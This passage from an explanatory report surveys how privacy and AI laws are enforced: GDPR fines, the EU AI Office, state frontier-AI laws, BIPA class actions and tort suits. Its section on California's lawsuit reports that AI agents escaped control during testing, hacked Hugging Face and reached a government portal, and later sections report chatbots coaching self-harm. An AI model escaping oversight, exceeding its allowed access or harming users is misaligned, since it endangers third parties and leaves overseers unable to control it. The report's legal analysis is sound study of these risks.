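Schrems's organization, noyb, used the authorities' own statistics to calculate that only 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. This figure understates enforcement, because some complaints are unfounded and an authority can settle others by getting a company to delete or hand over data. Still, a company deciding whether to obey the GDPR could fairly conclude that any one complaint is unlikely to cost it much.

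Large fines and slow cases coexist partly because the size of a fine depends on the company's revenue, while the number of cases an authority can finish depends on its staff. A few cases against very rich companies therefore produce most of the money, and the Meta fine alone is about a sixth of the European total. Large fines also cause some of the delay. An authority that wants to impose €1.2 billion has to prepare for years of litigation, and the company gains by prolonging it. At 4% interest, keeping €1.2 billion for another year is worth €48 million, which is more than the Irish regulator's 2024 budget. In terms of the deterrence formula, Europe has raised the penalty far more than the chance that a company has to pay it.

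An order can work much faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. About four weeks later it restored the service with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so no other country's authority was leading oversight of the company and Italy could act alone.

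In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation meant to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027 a lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more months for the most complex cases. The regulation also gives complainants and companies the same procedural rights in every country. It should help most with cases that sat in a queue, because it doesn't shorten appeals or give any authority more staff.

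The independence of Ireland's regulator is a separate concern, because the country relies on the technology companies it regulates for jobs and tax revenue. In 2025 its government appointed a former head of public policy at Facebook Ireland as one of its three data protection commissioners. But Ireland had fined TikTok €530 million that May, which is evidence that it does not simply protect technology companies.

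### California's privacy agency

The California Privacy Protection Agency can both write rules and fine a first offense, which neither the FTC nor Ireland's regulator can generally do. Its fines are small. In September 2025, Tractor Supply, a chain of farm-supply stores, paid the year's largest, $1.35 million, for ignoring opt-out signals and other violations. That was less than 0.01% of the chain's sales the year before, which were almost $15 billion. In early 2026 the agency fined PlayOn, which sells tickets for school sports, $1.1 million. It also fined Ford about $376,000 for making people confirm their email address before they could opt out.

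Companies have mostly settled these cases, probably because paying a fine this size costs less than fighting it. The agency can therefore close several cases a year with a few dozen staff, while Ireland has spent years on single cases. The agency has also chosen violations that are easy to prove, such as an opt-out form that asks for too much information, which an investigator can see by reading the form.

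The agency may soon be able to impose much larger fines on data brokers. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests that people make through a state website. A broker owes $200 a day for each request it ignores, so ignoring 10,000 requests would cost it $2 million a day.

The agency isn't fully insulated from politics. In April 2025 Governor Newsom urged its board to narrow draft rules on automated decisions, and the next draft dropped its references to AI.

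### The EU's AI Office

The EU gave enforcement of its rules for general-purpose AI models to the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, instead of using the lead-authority system. A developer therefore can't influence who regulates it by choosing where to put its headquarters. National authorities still enforce the AI Act's rules for most other AI systems.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and other information from a provider. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. For an evaluation, the Act lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. A provider that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation risks the same maximum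 fine as one that breaches its safety duties, so the AI Office can penalize it without first proving that its model was unsafe.

The unit that will use these powers has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The whole AI Office had more than 125 in 2025. A unit of 36 is generous by the standards of privacy enforcement, because the FTC's 40 privacy staff covered most of the American economy and only a handful of companies develop frontier models. But evaluating a frontier model takes rare skills, and people who have them can earn far more at the companies they would evaluate.

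The AI Office sent its first requests for information on Monday, August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models and followed the AI Office's supervision firsthand. Mondaq gives August 29, but that was a Saturday. That date may refer to a later stage of the same exercise, or it may be a mistake.

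One set of requests covered the security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in the previous year's informal talks. These companies apparently ignored a public and easily checked duty while the AI Office couldn't fine them, which suggests that persuasion alone had limited effect.

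The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq notes that under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request, although they can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, however, Mondaq treats the requests as binding.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain about the model's provider, and a well-supported complaint could lead to an investigation. The AI Office has more freedom to choose its cases than national data protection authorities, which have to handle every complaint about personal data and spend much of their time doing so.

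The EU's AI Office is less independent than a data protection authority because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. But the Commission has been willing to fine an American company despite the political risk. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The fine came two years after the Commission opened the case, and at that pace a case that began with the August requests wouldn't produce a fine until 2028.

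### The state offices

In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general enforces the penalties, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes. The emergency office mostly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. It is a sensible place to report that a model is about to cause a disaster, but less so for a near miss, where the main question is whether the developer broke the law. Because the emergency office can't sue, enforcement depends on the attorney general getting information from others.

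Employee reports are one way to bridge that gap. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and Lawfare traces this protection to criticism of OpenAI in 2024 over the exit agreements it pressed on departing staff. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, so it probably wouldn't have helped three safety employees whom OpenAI fired this fall for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of them had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

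Attorney General Rob Bonta has at least tried to add expertise. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". California voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so Bonta doesn't need Newsom's permission to sue. But he can't write rules to fill gaps in SB 53, and he has to persuade a court before anyone pays a penalty.

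New York chose a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department is used to examining companies before something goes wrong, and it has experience with computer security. In January 2025, PayPal paid it $2 million over security failures that had exposed customers' Social Security numbers. The new office can write rules, which could make vague parts of the RAISE Act more precise, but it can't widen the statute's definition of an incident. Illinois followed California in choosing its own emergency management agency. In both New York and Illinois, the attorney general brings the lawsuits, and neither arrangement takes effect until January.

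### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, less than four months after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the hacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The California Department of Justice's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing, put the models in an environment with known kinds of weakness, and then, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Around 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

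The state also says that OpenAI misled the public. The company had promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, and the complaint alleges that it didn't follow its own policies. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor. But OpenAI announced in September that it would lean toward disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", which makes not publishing the other cases harder to defend if they happened long before the suit.

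The suit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's claims about misleading statements fit it well. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that society gains less from unsafe tests than it stands to lose if agents damage companies, public services or people online. The California Attorney General's Office says in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

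The nuisance claim looks weaker. Hugging Face is based in New York, it found that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, and the state is relying heavily on what could happen next. But California courts have stretched nuisance law a long way before. Local governments that sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in homes won at trial, and the companies settled for $305 million, 19 years after the case began.

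Penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, at $2,500 per violation. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under similar consumer laws, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic implants. If a court counted OpenAI's safety statements the same way, the company could owe far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

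The court orders probably matter more. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said that a judge could order better monitoring. He also thought that discovery, which requires each side to hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could prevent that account from emerging.

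OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out, denies stonewalling, and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state points to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-statistics portal. Duball reports that OpenAI has also notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models. The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins too, but it is a weak defense because the state can enforce the law against one company without pursuing them all.

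The choice of laws suggests that SB 53 didn't give Bonta what he needed. He may still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful practice. But the emergency office considered the hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, and the state learned about the 80 incidents by investigating, after OpenAI had revealed the worst one. SB 53 also gave the state little help when, according to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted messages. California can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, while the AI Office can seek a fine for an incomplete answer.

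The suit's deception claim depends on what OpenAI had chosen to promise. That weakens the suit as proof that existing law is enough, although opponents of new AI laws have a point about speed. SB 53 could help with future cases of this kind because it requires large developers to publish detailed safety claims that a prosecutor can compare with their conduct.

The suit also shows that California was willing to act against its own financial interest. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

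### Other states and the FTC

Most government action against AI developers in the United States has concerned harm to chatbot users or people they target, rather than loss of control over AI.

| Start (2026) | Who acted | Company | Subject | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | California | xAI | Sexual images made with Grok | Investigation, then an order to stop |
| June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Harm to ChatGPT users | Lawsuit |
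| June | 42 attorneys general | OpenAI | Advertising, health data, minors and other subjects | Subpoena |
| September | FTC | OpenAI and other developers | Security after the Hugging Face attack | Investigation |
| October | Eight states | OpenAI | Harm to ChatGPT users | Lawsuits |
| November | California | OpenAI | Loss of control during testing | Lawsuit |

California's first move this year was against xAI. Days after opening an investigation, Attorney General Bonta demanded that the company stop the creation of sexual images of people without their consent (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

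Florida's suit is the most aggressive. The state accuses OpenAI of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The ten counts include consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance claims, and the state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In its complaint, the state also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which could deter an executive whose company can easily afford the fine. Florida had opened a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's role in a mass shooting at Florida State University.

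States also share the work of enforcement. In June, 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a joint subpoena covering topics from advertising to the handling of health data (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Detrow and Myrow report that 15 states also told it to preserve its records. Both parties are involved, since Republicans run the attorney general's offices in Florida and Pennsylvania and a Democrat runs California's. That makes it harder for OpenAI to count on an election to end the pressure.

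These cases rely mostly on consumer laws that are decades old. The laws fit chatbot cases reasonably well because the state can point to a particular user and conversation. They may be harder to apply when a model breaks into a stranger's computer, because there may be no customer to call as a witness.

The FTC's investigation covers the whole industry, and Detrow and Myrow warn that such inquiries can take years. An earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI, reported in July 2023, had led to no public case two years later. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, and he has more influence over the commission than his predecessors. If the FTC found that OpenAI had deceived the public about its testing, the likely result would be a consent order, and the company could be fined only if it broke that order.

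## Can injured people sue?

An agency chooses which cases to bring, and people whose complaints it ignores may have no other remedy. A private right of action lets them sue on their own. But most privacy violations cause each victim little or no financial loss that a court can measure, so an ordinary lawsuit would cost more than the victim could recover.

Several US privacy laws solve this problem with statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that the victim can claim without proving financial loss. Suppose a company unlawfully collects the fingerprints of 100,000 customers, and each can claim $1,000. A lawyer charging $400 an hour would use up one customer's claim in two and a half hours. But in a class action, a few customers sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Together the claims are worth $100 million, and a lawyer who expects a quarter of that can afford to fight a large company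 for years.

| Law | Statutory damages | Usually counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | $100 to $1,000, for willful violations | Person |
| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | $2,500 | Person |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | $500, or up to $1,500 if willful | Call, text or fax |
| Illinois BIPA | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless | Scan, until a 2024 amendment; now person |

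Congress passed the video law after a Washington newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Damages under the telephone law can grow quickly. In 2019 a federal jury found that ViSalus, a company selling weight-loss products, had made about 1.85 million illegal recorded calls. At $500 per call, the company owed $925 million. An appeals court later told the trial judge to reconsider whether such a large award was constitutional.

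### The Illinois biometric law

BIPA has produced the most important evidence on private suits over privacy. It requires a company to publish a policy on how long it keeps biometric data. Before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It can't sell the data, generally needs consent to share it, and must store it with reasonable care.

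Almost nobody sued for the first seven years. The first major cases began in 2015, and in 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court made them much easier to win. Stacy Rosenbach had sued the amusement park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without written notice or consent. Six Flags argued that the boy had suffered no actual injury. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, the court held that the violation of his rights under the act was enough to sue.

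The next big dispute was over how to count violations. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, scanned her fingerprint whenever she used the company's computer system. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a new claim arose with every scan. White Castle had warned that damages could exceed $17 billion. *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (Brennan, 2026), a later federal appeals court opinion, recounts that the Illinois court acknowledged the concern but asked the legislature to address it.

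If an employer's 500 workers scan their fingers when they arrive and when they leave, 250 days a year, they make 250,000 scans a year without having signed a release.

| | Each scan counts | Each person counts |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 250,000 | 500 |
| Liability at $1,000 | $250 million | $500,000 |
| Liability at $5,000 | $1.25 billion | $2.5 million |

Employers didn't pay the sums in the middle column. The Illinois Supreme Court also said in the White Castle case that judges had discretion over damages and could avoid destroying a business. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker. In the first BIPA case to reach a jury, the railroad BNSF faced a $228 million award for 45,600 drivers. The judge threw out the award because damages were discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million. Still, employers deciding whether to settle had to take the risk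 of a ruinous award seriously.

In August 2024, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769* changed how violations are counted. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and the person can recover at most once. A similar limit covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient. If the employer above also sent the scans to a payroll company without consent, each worker might recover once for the collection and once for the disclosure, for a total of $1 million at the lower rate.

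Legislators didn't specify whether the amendment applied to cases already in court. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, which could have been worth $7.5 million to him. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the region ruled that the new limit applied to his case too, because it changed only the remedy, not the company's duties. State courts can disagree, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* points out that Illinois appellate courts hadn't yet decided the question. Lawyers nevertheless expected the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Wood (2026) in *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026*.

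The smaller sum can still deter an employer. If it has a 10% chance of losing a suit, its expected liability at the lower rate is $50,000, while getting 500 signatures might cost $10,000 in staff time. Counting every scan would raise the expected liability to $25 million, far more than is needed to persuade a company to collect the signatures.

For a company with millions of users, even one recovery per person can add up to billions of dollars. A class of up to 6.5 million people is suing Apple over the feature that groups faces in its Photos app. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, calculates the $32.5 billion by assuming $5,000 per person. At the rate for negligence, the total would be $6.5 billion. Apple says it can't access the data the app uses to sort faces and doesn't know who is in a user's albums.

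Where a company keeps the data may decide such cases. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*, the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against Samsung in August because the users hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data. But the people suing Apple say it stores faceprints on its servers. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that in July the court also revived a suit over an online tool for trying on glasses. The trial judge must now look at more evidence on whether BIPA's health care exemption covers the tool.

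### What the suits changed

Facebook's settlement is the largest under BIPA. Users sued over a feature that recognized faces in photos and suggested whom to tag. Facebook first agreed to pay $550 million, but the judge thought this was too little, and in 2021 he approved $650 million. The class of about 6.9 million people could have claimed more than ten times as much, at $1,000 each. Later that year Facebook shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete more than a billion people's faceprints. The company cited public concern and uncertain regulation, and it was also under an FTC order, so the suit was probably one cause among several.

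Clearview AI is a clearer example. The company collected billions of photographs from the web and sold a service that identifies people by their faces. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued it in Illinois in 2020. A 2022 settlement bars Clearview from selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. It also bars sales to any government body in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The groups received no damages, and Clearview could keep its database and continue selling to police in other states.

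Other companies withheld products or features from Illinois. Sony didn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognizes faces, and Google left the state out when it launched an app that matched selfies to paintings. Meta turned off some face filters in Illinois in 2022. These decisions stopped some collection of biometric data, but they also kept the products and features from people who would have consented.

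Google and Meta also withheld these features in Texas, where only the attorney general can enforce the biometric law, so the threat of private suits can't be the whole explanation. But private lawyers were much faster. Texas's law had been in force since 2009, yet the state didn't bring a case until it sued Meta in 2022, seven years after Illinois residents had sued over much the same conduct. Private lawyers had established that Facebook's practice was risky before Texas filed. Texas did win more money than the Illinois residents had, with Meta paying it $1.4 billion in 2024.

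In the workplace, BIPA may do little more than make employers get a signed release. The act lets an employer make the release a condition of employment, so a worker who doesn't want to scan a finger may have to find another job. The 2024 amendment confirmed that an electronic signature is enough. Workers do at least learn what data the employer collects and how long it will be kept.

### Fees, technicalities and standing

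Class members often receive very little. In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. One man's wife learned through Beacon that he had bought her a ring. Users sued under the video privacy law, among others, and Facebook settled for $9.5 million. About $3 million went to legal fees, costs and the few named plaintiffs, and the rest went to a new privacy foundation. The other roughly 3.6 million class members got nothing. Facebook did shut Beacon down, so the suit changed its conduct.

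The Facebook biometric settlement was much better for users. The lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15% of the settlement, and people who filed a claim got nearly $400 each. About 22% of the class filed, compared with a median of 9% in the FTC's 2019 study of consumer class actions. The lawyers always earn more than any one member, but whether they earn more than all the members combined depends on the settlement.

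Some suits are about trivial mistakes. A 2003 amendment to the Fair Credit Reporting Act banned shops from printing a card's expiration date on a receipt. Customers filed hundreds of suits seeking fixed damages from shops that had hidden most of the card number but left the date. Congress concluded that the date didn't help thieves without the full number, and in 2008 it retroactively protected those shops. The rule was clear, but the damages had little relation to the danger.

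The US Supreme Court has limited these suits through standing, the rule that a person must have suffered a real injury to sue in federal court. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) began when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car and the dealer saw an alert on his credit report saying he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had matched only his first and last names to names on the list. It had put similar alerts in the files of 8,184 other people.

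A jury awarded the class more than $60 million under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that only the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had gone to a business had standing to seek damages over them. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the majority compared to an insulting letter written and left in a drawer. Congress can give people a right to sue, but after this ruling they must also show a concrete harm to sue in federal court.

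BIPA claimants can still sue in Illinois courts, which don't apply the federal test. When one group sued Clearview in state court, the company tried to move the case to federal court, which required it to argue that the plaintiffs had been injured. The plaintiffs successfully opposed the move by arguing that they hadn't been. The federal test is a bigger obstacle where only a federal statute gives people a claim, although state courts can hear many federal claims too.

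Companies can also prevent class actions through their terms of use. Since the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, courts have generally enforced clauses that require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. These terms don't usually bind bystanders who never accepted them.

### Is the liability out of proportion?

Business groups mainly object that statutory damages punish companies far beyond any harm they cause. Mondaq's *A Significant Win For Illinois Businesses*, written by defense lawyers, says people sought hundreds of millions or billions of dollars under BIPA "despite the fact that no actual harm occurred". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had urged the court in Clay's case to limit what plaintiffs could recover. The Chamber has also argued that private suits mostly benefit lawyers, and that an expert agency could make better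 policy than judges in different courts, who make it inconsistently.

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), American privacy law scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue that courts recognize financial loss and physical injury but often dismiss real harms like anxiety, loss of control over personal data and the risk of later misuse. Many of these harms are small for each person but add up. A company that does $5 worth of harm to each of 10 million people has done $50 million of harm, but none of them would sue for $5. Citron and Solove therefore think courts shouldn't demand proof of harm when the purpose of a suit is to deter violations.

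This is a good reason to have statutory damages, but it doesn't determine how large they should be. A worker's two-hundredth scan by the same clock adds very little to the harm of the first, so counting damages per scan was hard to defend on these grounds. The 2024 amendment ended the per-scan count and kept the right to sue.

In *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022), law professor Lauren Henry Scholz argues against relying on agencies alone. She says private suits add money and information that agencies don't have, and let people defend their own dignity rather than wait for an official to act. Illinois's seven-year lead over Texas supports her first point. Her second point is weaker for class actions, because most class members do nothing except receive an email.

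### The whistleblower exception

None of the three state frontier laws lets a member of the public sue a developer for breaking it. Even Illinois, whose residents can sue companies for unlawfully collecting their fingerprints, gave its attorney general exclusive power to enforce SB 315. If a developer there skips the yearly audit, its customers and competitors can only complain to the state.

The only people who can sue under California's SB 53 are employees whose employers retaliate against them for reporting a danger. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of the act, such as a false statement about safety or a failure to report an incident. But only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" are protected if they report a catastrophic risk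 that doesn't break the law. It is unclear whether that group includes, say, security engineers, or only the safety team.

The institute mainly criticizes the threshold. The danger must meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who thinks a model could kill 40 people, rather than more than 50, isn't protected on this ground. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a serious danger to even one person. An engineer also has to estimate the damage from something that hasn't happened, and could lose their job if a court finds the estimate unreasonable.

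Contractors and outside evaluators aren't protected, although developers often use contractors to test models. The San Francisco Public Press attributes some of the gaps to late amendments that narrowed eligibility (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

Lawyers disagree about what a successful whistleblower can win. The institute says damages and an injunction, while Regulatory Oversight, a blog by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, says only an injunction and legal fees. They may be describing different claims. California's general whistleblower law lets employees recover damages for retaliation over reports of lawbreaking, while SB 53's own section on catastrophic risk mentions injunctions and legal fees. If so, an employee who reports a lawful but dangerous model has the weaker remedy. The state can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000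 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

The act does help in more modest ways. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits it with recognizing that employees need a secure channel for their concerns. Large developers must let certain employees report anonymously and update them each month. They must also tell the board about the reports every quarter, so directors can't easily claim later that nobody warned them.

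### Suits against chatbot makers

People harmed by AI can also sue under ordinary law, without a new statute. Most private cases so far concern chatbot users who died or became seriously ill. According to a review of court records (Moen 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026.

The most important ruling came in a case that never reached trial. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google and others in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that Character.AI's companion chatbot had caused his death. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech and that the app wasn't a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims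 about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it.

This matters because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling and no jury heard the evidence. Moen reports that the settlement was part of a global agreement with many claimants, and that the agreement's terms aren't on the public docket.

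Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). The company, worth $1 billion in 2023, had agreed before filing to license some of its intellectual property to Disney for $20 million. It faced copyright claims as well as the families' suits. By the time it filed, it had introduced new limits for minors, and even without a verdict, the families' suits had helped persuade California to pass laws on chatbot safety.

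OpenAI faces more suits and has far more money. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company over ChatGPT's role in his death. The same day, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated this case with eleven others in February 2026. Among other things, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and told people how to harm themselves.

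The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that some of the twelve cases use negligence per se. Under this doctrine, breaking a safety statute can count as carelessness in a suit by someone the statute was meant to protect, even if the statute gives nobody a right to sue. A future victim might make the same argument with SB 53. No court has decided whether that would work, and the victim would still have to prove that the breach caused the injury.

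Plaintiffs can also use a company's published rules as evidence. In October the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over a plan that ChatGPT allegedly made for stopping her medication. They point out that OpenAI's rulebook for its models treated copyright as a firm limit but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI hadn't answered in court, and it has since withdrawn the model.

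Private plaintiffs have won some early orders. In April a woman who said her former partner was using ChatGPT to plan violence against her asked a San Francisco judge for help. In less than one business day, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). No agency in this field has acted that fast, but OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring it.

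Suits by people who weren't users are especially relevant to frontier AI. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role. On November 25 the company asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims, arguing that they have no basis in established law (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court agrees, bystanders hurt by a chatbot's user will find it much harder to sue the developer. The legal question would be different for a model that acts without any user's request, as in the Hugging Face hack, because the developer couldn't blame a human criminal.

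Lawsuits over social media suggest that juries may be sympathetic to injured people. In March, juries in Los Angeles and Santa Fe found that Meta's products were harmful to children, though Meta is appealing both verdicts (Los Angeles Times, *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence*, 2026). A private plaintiff brought the Los Angeles case, and New Mexico's attorney general brought the Santa Fe case.

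### Strict liability and the limits of a company's money

To win an ordinary negligence suit, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would have. That would be difficult because no court has decided what reasonable care means in testing a model that can hack. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI's models caused the damage. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

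Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants to extend strict liability to advanced AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers know most about the risks and should pay for the harm whether or not anyone can prove carelessness. Developers would then have a reason to look for safety measures that no regulator had thought of. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 took a similar approach to injuries to people who weren't using the model.

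Statutory damages would do less here than they did in privacy, because fixed sums work when a company wrongs millions of people slightly, and these incidents have had few victims. At BIPA's higher rate of $5,000, the 100 organizations that OpenAI has notified of misbehavior by its models could together claim $500,000.

Large disasters have the opposite problem, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Clearview couldn't afford to pay the class that sued it, so in 2025 a judge approved its second settlement, which gave the class a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million. The victims will now profit if Clearview sells more face recognition. A similar stake in an AI developer might be worth nothing if a disaster had bankrupted the company.

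Weil's answer is to make developers pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages to cover the disasters for which the company could never pay. In simplified form, the right amount is

D = (q × H) / r

where H is the harm from the disaster, q is its probability, r is the probability of a smaller accident that leads to a successful suit, and D is the punitive damages in that suit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion, so D is $20 billion. A developer worth $50 billion could pay that, and it would face the full expected cost of the risk when it decided whether to release the model.

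The amount depends heavily on q, which nobody can measure well. If the jury thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000, the damages would fall to $200 million. The smaller accident also has to share a cause with the disaster, or the company could prevent the accident without making the disaster less likely. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for actual harm. A $20 billion award for a hack that did $1 million of damage would be 20,000 times the compensation, so courts would probably strike it down under current law.

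Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would have a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more if they were weak, much as a nuclear plant's record with INPO affects its premiums. But insurers may not want to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from corporate policies. If developers couldn't buy the required insurance, the rule would in effect ban them from releasing their models, unless the government shared the risk.

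## Do companies change their conduct or only their paperwork?

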